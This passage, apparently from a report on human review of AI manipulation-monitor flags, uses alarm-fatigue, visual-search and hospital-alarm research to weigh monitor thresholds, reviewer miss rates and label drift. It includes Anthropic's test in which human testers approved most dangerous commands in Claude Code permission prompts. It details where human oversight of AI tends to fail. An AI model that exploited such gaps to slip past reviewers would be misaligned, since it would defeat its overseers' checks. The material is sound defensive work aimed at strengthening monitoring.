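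Lowering a monitor's threshold creates the same combination of unreliable alarms and a heavier workload if the same staff must clear every flag. Limiting the number of flags per reviewer could do more to keep reviewers checking carefully than making each check a little faster.

### Judging security alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a task closer to transcript review, in which participants could get the answer wrong. They judged whether simulated alerts about computer break-ins were true or false. In one group, 50% of the alerts were false, compared with 86% in the other.

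The group with more false alerts was 40% slower, and the precision of its judgements was 47% lower. Sensitivity, the share of true alerts that participants recognised, did not differ significantly between the groups. So this task did not clearly show the cry-wolf effect, in which more false alerts make people overlook true ones.

The fall in precision also doesn't prove that people judged less well. Suppose participants in both groups upheld 80% of true alerts and 17% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, precision would be 82% when half of the alerts are true and 43% when 14% are, a relative fall of 47% with no change in anyone's judgement.

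The slowdown is more worrying for an operator. If manipulation reviewers slowed down as much, a flag that normally took five minutes would take seven, and 1,000 flags would take 117 hours instead of 83. Reviewers would then handle fewer flags per hour as precision fell, so an operator who estimated their capacity under a strict threshold would overestimate how many flags they could handle under a lenient one.

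### Changing the threshold and telling reviewers about it

People don't adjust immediately to a change in reliability. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which participants identified underwater vessels with an automated aid. For some, the aid's accuracy alternated between 55% and 95%. When the aid started out poor and improved, participants slowly came to use it more. When it started out good and got worse, their use changed more. An operator who tries a low threshold for a month and then raises it again may therefore have to wait for reviewers to trust the flags again.

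Telling reviewers a monitor's precision may help. In a study by Wang and colleagues (2009), participants used an imperfect aid to distinguish friendly soldiers from enemies. Those who knew its precision relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. Exaggerating reliability seems less promising. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave participants an aid that was right 75% of the time and told some of them it was more or less reliable than that. The false information had no effect on compliance or reliance over two to four days of work.

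Telling reviewers the monitor's true precision could also backfire if that precision is very low. A reviewer who learns that 1.4% of flags are true may reasonably conclude that most can be closed at a glance. The operator would have to explain why avoiding a single miss justifies so many false flags, and give reviewers enough time to check flags carefully.

### Applying the results to a review queue

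A manipulation monitor's flags might be less reliable than the alarms in any of these experiments. Manzey and colleagues tested precision as low as 10%, at which a student saw about four true alarms in 13 minutes. At the 1.5 threshold, a reviewer who opened 96 flags in a working day would see about one true flag. Reviewers may also overlook manipulation in conversations they do read because it is so rare.

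The advantage of a strict threshold doesn't depend on people matching probabilities exactly. To catch as many cases at the 1.5 threshold as at 3.5, the discouraged reviewers in the example would have to act on 19% of the true flags. Students who couldn't check whether alarms were true responded to only about 16% of them, even when 10% were true. People are unlikely to act on a larger share when almost every alarm is false. Reviewers who can check alarms might act on more of them, but only if their workload allows it.

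Laboratory volunteers also learn how reliable their alarms are much faster than reviewers can. Dixon and colleagues' students got feedback after every trial, and Manzey and colleagues' students heard a buzzer after each mistake during training. A reviewer who closes a true flag usually hears nothing more about it. If 10% of flags are true and the reviewer wrongly closes 40% of those, the reviewer will confirm manipulation in only 6% of flags, which makes the monitor look worse than it is. Wrongly upholding false flags would have the opposite effect. Showing reviewers the results of some re-examined cases would help them judge the monitor's reliability more accurately.

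Short sessions may also hide alarm fatigue. Dixon and colleagues' main trials took 40 minutes, and Manzey and colleagues' longest sessions had two blocks of about 13 minutes each. In the second block, students who couldn't check responded to fewer of the least reliable alarms, while those who could check ignored fewer alarms than before. The students were probably learning which strategy worked, rather than wearing down as people might over months of false alarms.

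Finally, the students had little at stake. Manzey and colleagues suggest that equal penalties for misses and false alarms may have made students more willing to ignore alarms than people in a real control room would be. But Bliss found that more urgent alarms changed response rates only modestly, so telling reviewers that manipulation is serious may not be enough to keep them attentive. Responding to an alarm in the simulated plant also took just a click, and reviewers who have to read a long conversation and justify their decision may be less willing to respond.

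## Experiments on reviewing material in which the target is rare

In the alarm experiments, many people learned from false alarms to respond less often. But people also miss rare things when no alarm has misled them. Someone who checks X-rays of luggage is more likely to overlook a knife if one bag in a hundred contains one than if half the bags do. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

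A reviewer who distrusts the monitor may close flags without reading them, while one affected only by rarity reads every flag and still overlooks more of the true ones. A low threshold can cause both problems, because it makes true flags rare in the queue. The low-prevalence effect depends on how common manipulation is among the outputs that reviewers see, which is the monitor's precision. In the bell-curve example, precision is 1.4% at a threshold of 1.5, 10% at 2.5 and 57% at 3.5. Even 1.4% is well above the 0.1% that reviewers would see if they read outputs at random.

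### How many rare targets people miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults. Each person searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

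| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The next table applies the miss rates of the group without corrections to the million outputs in the example. It uses the rate for 2% prevalence at the 1.5 threshold, which slightly understates the misses because only 1.4% of those flags are true.

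| Threshold | True flags | Assumed miss rate | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 933 | 31% | 644 |
| 2.5 | 691 | 19% | 560 |
| 3.5 | 309 | 10% | 278 |

The lowest threshold still catches the most cases, so a low-prevalence effect of this size would not by itself justify a strict threshold. But it does reduce the gain from lowering the threshold. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5 catches 84 more cases, compared with 218 if reviewers missed 10% at every threshold. Each additional case caught therefore comes with about 720 more false flags instead of about 280.

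### Why people miss them

One explanation is that people demand more evidence when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that volunteers searching for rare tools missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms than when tools were common, as we would expect if they needed to be surer before reporting a tool. A manipulation reviewer might likewise uphold a flag on a guilt-laden remark when half the queue is manipulative, but dismiss the same remark when almost none of it is.

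People may also stop searching too soon, because they learn to answer faster after many displays with no tool. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, participants answered 231 milliseconds faster on the displays leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a success. A reviewer who stops early might close a long conversation before reaching the manipulative part.

However, speed can't be the whole explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven later attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together.

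Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses were slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Among participants who could correct their answers, the miss rate did not differ significantly between prevalence levels. But that group had only ten people, and they still missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones, so the experiment can't rule out a remaining effect of prevalence.

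Slips should matter less when each decision takes minutes. Fleck and Mitroff argued this about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a laboratory study in which prevalence did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy.

Wolfe describes a later test that did find a difference. In a test session, radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also added those cases to the hospital's normal screening work over many months. In North American screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. The miss rate for the added cases was about 30% in normal screening, more than double the rate in the test session, while false alarms were somewhat less common. Ordinary work differs from a test session in other ways, such as interruptions, so rarity may not account for the whole increase. Still, this is better evidence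 about professional reviewers than searches by students, and it makes hasty key presses an unlikely explanation for the effect.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If the same is true of people reviewing AI outputs for manipulation, shorter shifts may help more than reminders to be thorough.

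### Rare kinds of manipulation

Reviewers may almost never see some forms of manipulation, even in a queue that contains plenty of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, suggested that players had adjusted to how often each item appeared and gave the rarest ones low priority. The paper on this analysis, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

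Suppose a tenth of manipulative outputs try to make users doubt their own memory. At the 1.5 threshold, these would make up about 0.14% of flags, within the range where players missed nearly three-quarters of the items. At 3.5, they would make up almost 6%. Reviewers could therefore miss most examples of one form of manipulation even if their average miss rate looks acceptable. The comparison assumes that reviewers search for each form separately, as players apparently did for each item, but some forms share features.

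### Malicious emails

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found a similar effect with emails instead of the images used in the searches described so far. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks per person). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer.

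This experiment is closer to manipulation review because the attacks arrived in messages and the participants had other work to do. But the participants handled incoming mail, whereas a reviewer judges a conversation that a monitor has already flagged. At the lowest attack rate, each participant also received only three attacks, so we can learn little about how individuals differ.

Few experiments use realistic rates, for practical reasons. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, though it acknowledges that phishing makes up a much smaller share of most people's email. A realistic rate would have required participants to assess many more messages. Balanced tests like this one may overstate how well people detect rare attacks.

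Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as software removes more of them. Automatically blocking the highest-scoring outputs could affect manipulation reviewers in the same way. In the example, blocking everything that scores 4 or more would reduce the share of true flags in the queue from 57% to 43% at the 3.5 threshold, and from 10% to 8% at 2.5. These changes are small compared with the drop from 50% to 10% that roughly doubled the miss rate in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The paradox would matter more if software removed nearly all of the manipulation and left most of the false flags.

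### When people see more threats

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% for some students, those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

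The same happened with more complex judgements. In one study, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. Those shown fewer threatening faces over time began to judge milder faces as threats. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics board and read short research proposals. The share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for one group, which then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

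This widening of a category is called prevalence-induced concept change. Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent it. Telling them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent participants did not prevent it either, though the shift was smaller in the group that could earn the money. When blue dots became more common, students became less willing to call ambiguous dots blue.

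The ethics study is the most relevant to manipulation review, since both involve judging text against a standard that people interpret differently. A reviewer who rarely sees threats or gaslighting might start upholding flags on mild flattery or an emphatic but honest warning.

### Feedback

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback could explain the conflicting results. The researchers analysed data from 51 people who judged dots online, first with half of the dots blue and then with 10% blue. When the computer told people after each answer whether it was right, they became less willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rarer. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed.

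Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say no and try to compensate. With feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, because there are more harmless items to get wrong, so they become more cautious about saying yes.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar difference when people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

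Fleck and Mitroff found more misses of rare targets even without feedback, possibly because they told people in advance how common targets would be. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who had first judged shapes with feedback stayed strict after it stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who missed more rare matches with feedback but showed neither effect without it.

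A manipulation reviewer who gets little feedback might therefore start counting more replies as manipulation, while one who knows that true flags are rare might become stricter about what counts. Reviewers could also become stricter if they hear mostly about their false positives, which will happen if a product team complains whenever they block a good reply but nobody reports the manipulation they overlook. Operators can't safely assume which error will be more common, and it may differ between reviewers on the same team.

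### How reviewers' errors distort the labels

If an operator uses reviewers' decisions to tune a monitor, the reviewers' errors may make the threshold worse. At a threshold of 2.5, the monitor in the example raises 691 true flags and 6,203 false ones. Suppose strict reviewers uphold 60% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, while lenient reviewers, who have widened their idea of manipulation, uphold 95% and 10%.

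| | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| True flags upheld | 415 | 656 |
| False flags upheld | 62 | 620 |
| Apparent precision (actual: 10%) | 7% | 19% |

When reviewers are strict about what they count as manipulation, it seems rarer than it is, so the operator may raise the threshold and miss more cases. A larger share of the remaining flags would be correct, which might make reviewers less strict again, but the operator might never discover the cases that fell below the higher threshold.

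Nearly half of the flags that lenient reviewers uphold are false, but the operator may conclude that manipulation is common and lower the threshold. True flags would then make up a smaller share of the queue, which could make reviewers even more lenient. Lenient labels could also hide progress. If developers made the chatbot less manipulative, reviewers might uphold more borderline flags, so the number of confirmed cases would barely fall.

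A detector retrained on these decisions would learn their errors. It would learn to give low scores to subtle manipulation if the labels were strict, and high scores to harmless replies that merely sound emotional or urgent if the labels were lenient.

An operator could detect such shifts by having reviewers judge the same set of borderline outputs every few months, mixed in with new flags. If reviewers uphold more or fewer of the repeated outputs than before, their standard has probably changed. Without such a set, the operator can't easily distinguish a change in the reviewers from a change in the chatbot.

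### Adding known cases

Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, and only one worked. They interrupted a search for rare targets, done without feedback, with bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms, which would be a problem in a queue where most flags are false.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* spread known targets through the search instead and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced the effect most for targets of the same kind as the known ones. Known examples of guilt appeals may therefore do little to help reviewers notice false urgency. An operator would need examples of every form of manipulation it wanted reviewers to catch, and would have to exclude them from its estimates of precision.

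### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Participants in most of these experiments had been told what to look for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test in which participants had not been told. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for a user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use it in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

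The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier that checks what the agent is about to do blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so human review was a poor backup here.

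Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands were not much harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say that it randomised the prompt's position. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others or had different tasks. The overall refusal rate of 13.6% doesn't depend on this comparison, and with 1,053 testers its margin of error is about two percentage points.

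The experiment can't separate the effect of rarity on missed flags from the effect of the routine prompts that came first. The dangerous command appeared in one prompt per session, and by then testers may have learned from the routine prompts that they could approve without reading. Rarity alone seems unlikely to explain a 95% miss rate late in the session, given that Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31% of tools at 2% prevalence. Those volunteers knew they were looking for tools, while the testers were trying to complete coding work.

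The comparison with the classifier provides limited information because Anthropic reports no false alarm rates for this test. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it planned to let the classifier replace most permission prompts by default.

A manipulation queue differs from the experiment in several ways. Permission prompts appear for routine actions, whereas a monitor flags outputs that look suspicious. Reviewers are also looking for manipulation, which should make them more attentive than people trying to finish a program. The testers had less to lose than developers would, since the code wasn't theirs, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. But a reader can recognise a clearly dangerous command from a line or two, while manipulation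 may emerge only over a long conversation.

These differences affect which threshold catches more cases. If reviewers caught 13.6% of true flags at the 1.5 threshold, they would find 127 cases, fewer than half of the 278 they would find at 3.5 with a 10% miss rate. If their miss rate at 1.5 were only as high as that of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, they would find 644, far more than at 3.5. Placing known examples at random points in the queue would show which rate is closer to the reviewers' own.

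## Hospital alarms and what happened when they were reduced

Intensive care nurses work among unreliable alarms for years, whereas volunteers in the alarm experiments spent about an hour with one. A patient can also die if a nurse ignores a real alarm. Many hospitals have deliberately reduced the number of alarms, so hospital studies offer evidence both on how staff respond to frequent false alarms and on what happens after a hospital raises the threshold.

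### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days in March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 77 beds. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear nearly 190 alarms from their beds alone in a 12-hour shift.

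Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8% of them false. Precision was therefore about 11%, close to the example manipulation monitor's precision at the 2.5 threshold. The nurse scientists had clearer standards than manipulation reviewers do. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% (a kappa of 0.86).

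Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The next table breaks down the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. It leaves out seven that the researchers could not classify.

| Ventricular tachycardia alarms | Number |
|---|---|
| False | 3,352 |
| True, but the patient's implanted device ended the episode (all from one patient) | 334 |
| True, lasted less than 30 seconds | 156 |
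| True, lasted 30 seconds or more | 12 |

Guidelines recommend treating this rhythm in hospital only if it causes symptoms or lasts at least 30 seconds. Of the 3,861 alarms, 13% were true, but only 12 (0.3%) met the 30-second standard. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients.

A few patients produced a large share of the alarms. One patient accounted for 5,725 (45%) of the 12,671 alarms that the researchers checked, while 211 patients produced none of the six kinds they checked. Another patient, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, set off about 30,000 alarms in six days.

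A few users could likewise produce most of the flags in a manipulation queue. A novelist who uses a chatbot to write a con artist's dialogue might generate hundreds of flags a week, and raising the threshold for every user to reduce them would risk missing manipulation in other conversations. An operator should therefore check where the flags come from before changing the threshold.

Drew and colleagues checked alarms, not the hours when the monitors were silent, so their study doesn't give a miss rate.

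### Where the unnecessary alarms come from

Many alarms came from default limits that didn't suit the patient. The hospital's monitors sounded when a heart rate exceeded 130 beats a minute, but one patient with an irregular heartbeat averaged 130 to 135. Because nobody raised that patient's limit, the monitor produced 15,433 high heart rate alarms. Drew and colleagues suggest that a monitor could detect such a pattern and prompt the nurse to consider changing the setting.

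Movement causes false alarms. Brushing teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia. A monitor with five electrodes records seven views of the heartbeat, called leads, and sometimes six show the disturbance while the seventh shows a normal rhythm. The monitors often failed to use this information. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, the researchers could see heartbeats in at least one lead. Better software could have avoided many of these alarms without making the monitor less sensitive.

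Monitors also raise alarms for very brief changes. In a 16-bed cardiac unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms about a part of the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply. The usual criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of these alarms lasted less than that. Patients often set them off by changing position in bed.

A short delay before the alarm sounds would remove many of these. Drew and colleagues calculate that waiting ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from the patient with the implanted device. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed more, but would also have delayed the warning in all 12 life-threatening episodes.

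Some alarms remain in use after the reason for them is gone. A third of the alarms in the study were for premature heartbeats, which doctors once treated with drugs. Doctors stopped treating these beats routinely after a trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. The monitors still detect them, though this hospital had already silenced the alerts. An operator could similarly ask what a reviewer would do about each kind of manipulation flag.

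### Do false alarms slow nurses down?

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of alarms needing action ranged from under 1% to 36% across different hospital settings. Only two of the 24 observational studies it covered tested whether nurses responded more slowly when there were more alarms.

Voepel-Lewis and others found in 2013 that nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and the number of false alarms.

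In a 2015 video study of children in hospital, led by the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide, about 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ward needed action. Nurses responded more slowly when there had been more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours.

This looks like alarm fatigue, but workload could produce the same pattern. A patient whose monitor sounds constantly may also need more care, and a nurse who is busy with one patient can't walk over to another. Bonafide and his colleagues then ran a larger video study, covering 100 children and 38 nurses, which took account of staffing and other circumstances. As Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Other things did:

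| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

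The nurses seem to have been choosing which alarms could wait. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that they responded to the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. Only 0.4% of the alarms needed action, and at that rate the discouraged reviewers in the earlier example would have done far worse. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. A nurse may reasonably take longer if a parent is at the bedside and can call for help.

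The study doesn't rule out fatigue. Every nurse in it worked among frequent unnecessary alarms, so comparing one two-hour period with another may not detect an effect that builds up over years. The slower responses of experienced nurses could reflect better judgement or a habit of ignoring alarms. Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which suggests ordinary tiredness. Fifty urgent alarms are too few to rule out rare failures. If nurses neglected one urgent alarm in 50, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that the study would see none neglected.

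Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that no one working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

A Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), also found that staff gave priority to serious alarms. Across 396,011 alarms from three hospitals, staff typically confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that an extra 50 alarms an hour would add about ten seconds to the response to a less severe alarm, but less than half a second to a severe one. They didn't know which alarms were false, and they measured how quickly staff confirmed alarms, not how quickly they treated patients.

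In interviews, staff said responsibility for alarms was unclear. One doctor described colleagues ignoring the beeping because they thought it was someone else's problem. A shared review queue could have the same weakness if no one is responsible for a particular flag.

### Repeated computer reminders

Alerts in electronic health records resemble manipulation flags more than bedside alarms do, because the clinician has to read a message and decide whether it matters. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and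 almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If more reminders cause this drop, adding them eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. The next table assumes that clinicians accept 40% of reminders when they get one per visit. The acceptance rate is then about 20% at three per visit, close to the rate in the study.

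| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

The total peaks at three reminders, and six reminders achieve no more than one does. An operator faces the same trade-off when lowering a manipulation monitor's threshold. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, so many clinicians may have been past the peak.

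But the 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients with more complicated problems and less time for each one. A clinician's number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so the volume of work doesn't seem to explain the result.

Acceptance also fell as repetition increased, by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats of this kind. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed later copies 88% of the time. Dismissing the copies may be sensible, since another vaccine reminder adds nothing if the patient has already refused the vaccine.

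An operator could similarly combine repeated flags from one conversation into a single case. The case should still show each flag, because repeated pressure on a user may be what makes the conversation harmful.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians gradually start to ignore a reminder. Of the six new reminders they followed, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and that may have been because patients got the vaccine elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

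We can't tell from the study how many dismissals were mistakes, because nobody reviewed the individual alerts. Some dismissals certainly are mistakes. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, describes a teenager who received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic. Colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts".

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued may not reveal this problem. One interviewee in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the system's alerts were ineffective and staff didn't rely on them.

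### A sepsis monitor at four health systems

Hospitals also use software that, like a manipulation monitor, gives each case a score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The company Epic sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

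| Health system | Threshold | Precision per hospital visit | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The second version was better than the original, whose precision was 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But it still missed 40% of cases at these thresholds, and most of its alerts were false. If sepsis were as rare as manipulation is in the bell-curve example, MetroHealth's precision would fall from 20% to about 1.5% at the same error rates.

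The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases than expected if it had used Emory's threshold. The operator of a manipulation monitor should likewise test a threshold separately on each service that uses it.

Precision also depends on whether it is counted per visit or per score. Per visit, 13% to 26% of the model's warnings were right at some point during the patient's stay, but only 3% to 5% of individual high scores came within the 12 hours before sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap for the same model, with a precision of 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. A company could make a manipulation monitor look several times more precise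 by reporting its results per conversation when reviewers receive flags for individual replies.

Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

The 60% sensitivity overstates how well the model detects sepsis. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model can't give a reliable score. The researchers excluded these patients, as Epic recommends. Counting them as misses would reduce sensitivity there to about 42%. The study's definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered tests and antibiotics, so cases that staff never recognised don't count as misses.

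### What happened when hospitals cut their alarms

Hospitals can easily reduce alarms, but finding out whether patients are safer is harder. Of the eight intervention studies in the *Systematic Review*, only five measured safety. The next table shows four of the eight: a 2010 study by Graham and Cvach, two 2014 studies led by Whalen and by Dandoy, and a 1997 randomised trial led by Rheineck-Leyssius. It also includes a 2025 study of children's units by Yang and colleagues, as summarised by Philips (2026), a maker of patient monitors.

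| Study | Main changes | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and Cvach | Wider limits, new alarm priorities | 43% fewer | Not reported |
| Whalen | Wider limits, new alarm priorities | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Dandoy | Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes, earlier end to monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deterioration |
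| Yang | Fewer alarms that need no action | 75% and 82% fewer in two units | No increase in emergency resuscitations |
| Rheineck-Leyssius | Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | More patients with low oxygen |

The randomised trial is the most informative because it changed only the threshold and measured the problem the alarm was meant to prevent. With the lower oxygen limit, 6% of patients had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% at the standard limit. So the hospital could have avoided 61% of its alarms, but about four more patients per 100 would have had such an episode. A minute of low oxygen may do no lasting harm, and the patients were in a recovery room after surgery, where staff are close by. But the result shows that a large cut in alarms can increase the problem they are meant to prevent, and a hospital that only counted alarms would not have noticed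 the increase.

The more reassuring results come from before-and-after comparisons, in which other changes could have affected patients at the same time. They also rely on counts of rare events, which can hide a real increase in harm. Suppose a unit normally has ten cardiac arrests a year and the new settings cause three more. A rise from 10 to 13 is well within normal variation, so the hospital could truthfully report no significant increase. Yang's alarm reduction lasted, with 74% fewer alarms after two years, but that doesn't rule out a small increase in harm.

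Hospitals have also disagreed about which alarms to cut. After Drew and colleagues' study, their hospital silenced alarms for a slow type of abnormal heart rhythm that needs no treatment according to guidelines. The researchers expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Whalen's team gave the same rhythm the highest priority to make sure nurses looked at it. Each hospital could describe its decision as an improvement in alarm management because the two had different goals.

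Researchers often estimate the effect of a delay by applying new settings to old recordings. Drew and colleagues cite a calculation by Welch that lengthening the delay on oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of them. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings* used records from 962 intensive care patients. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds would have reduced alarms by 62%. An operator could run the same kind of test on stored manipulation scores with little effort. But such a test can't show how people would respond to the new alarms, or what would happen to patients whose alarms came later. In the 1997 trial's data, a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower oxygen limit did, but it would also have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

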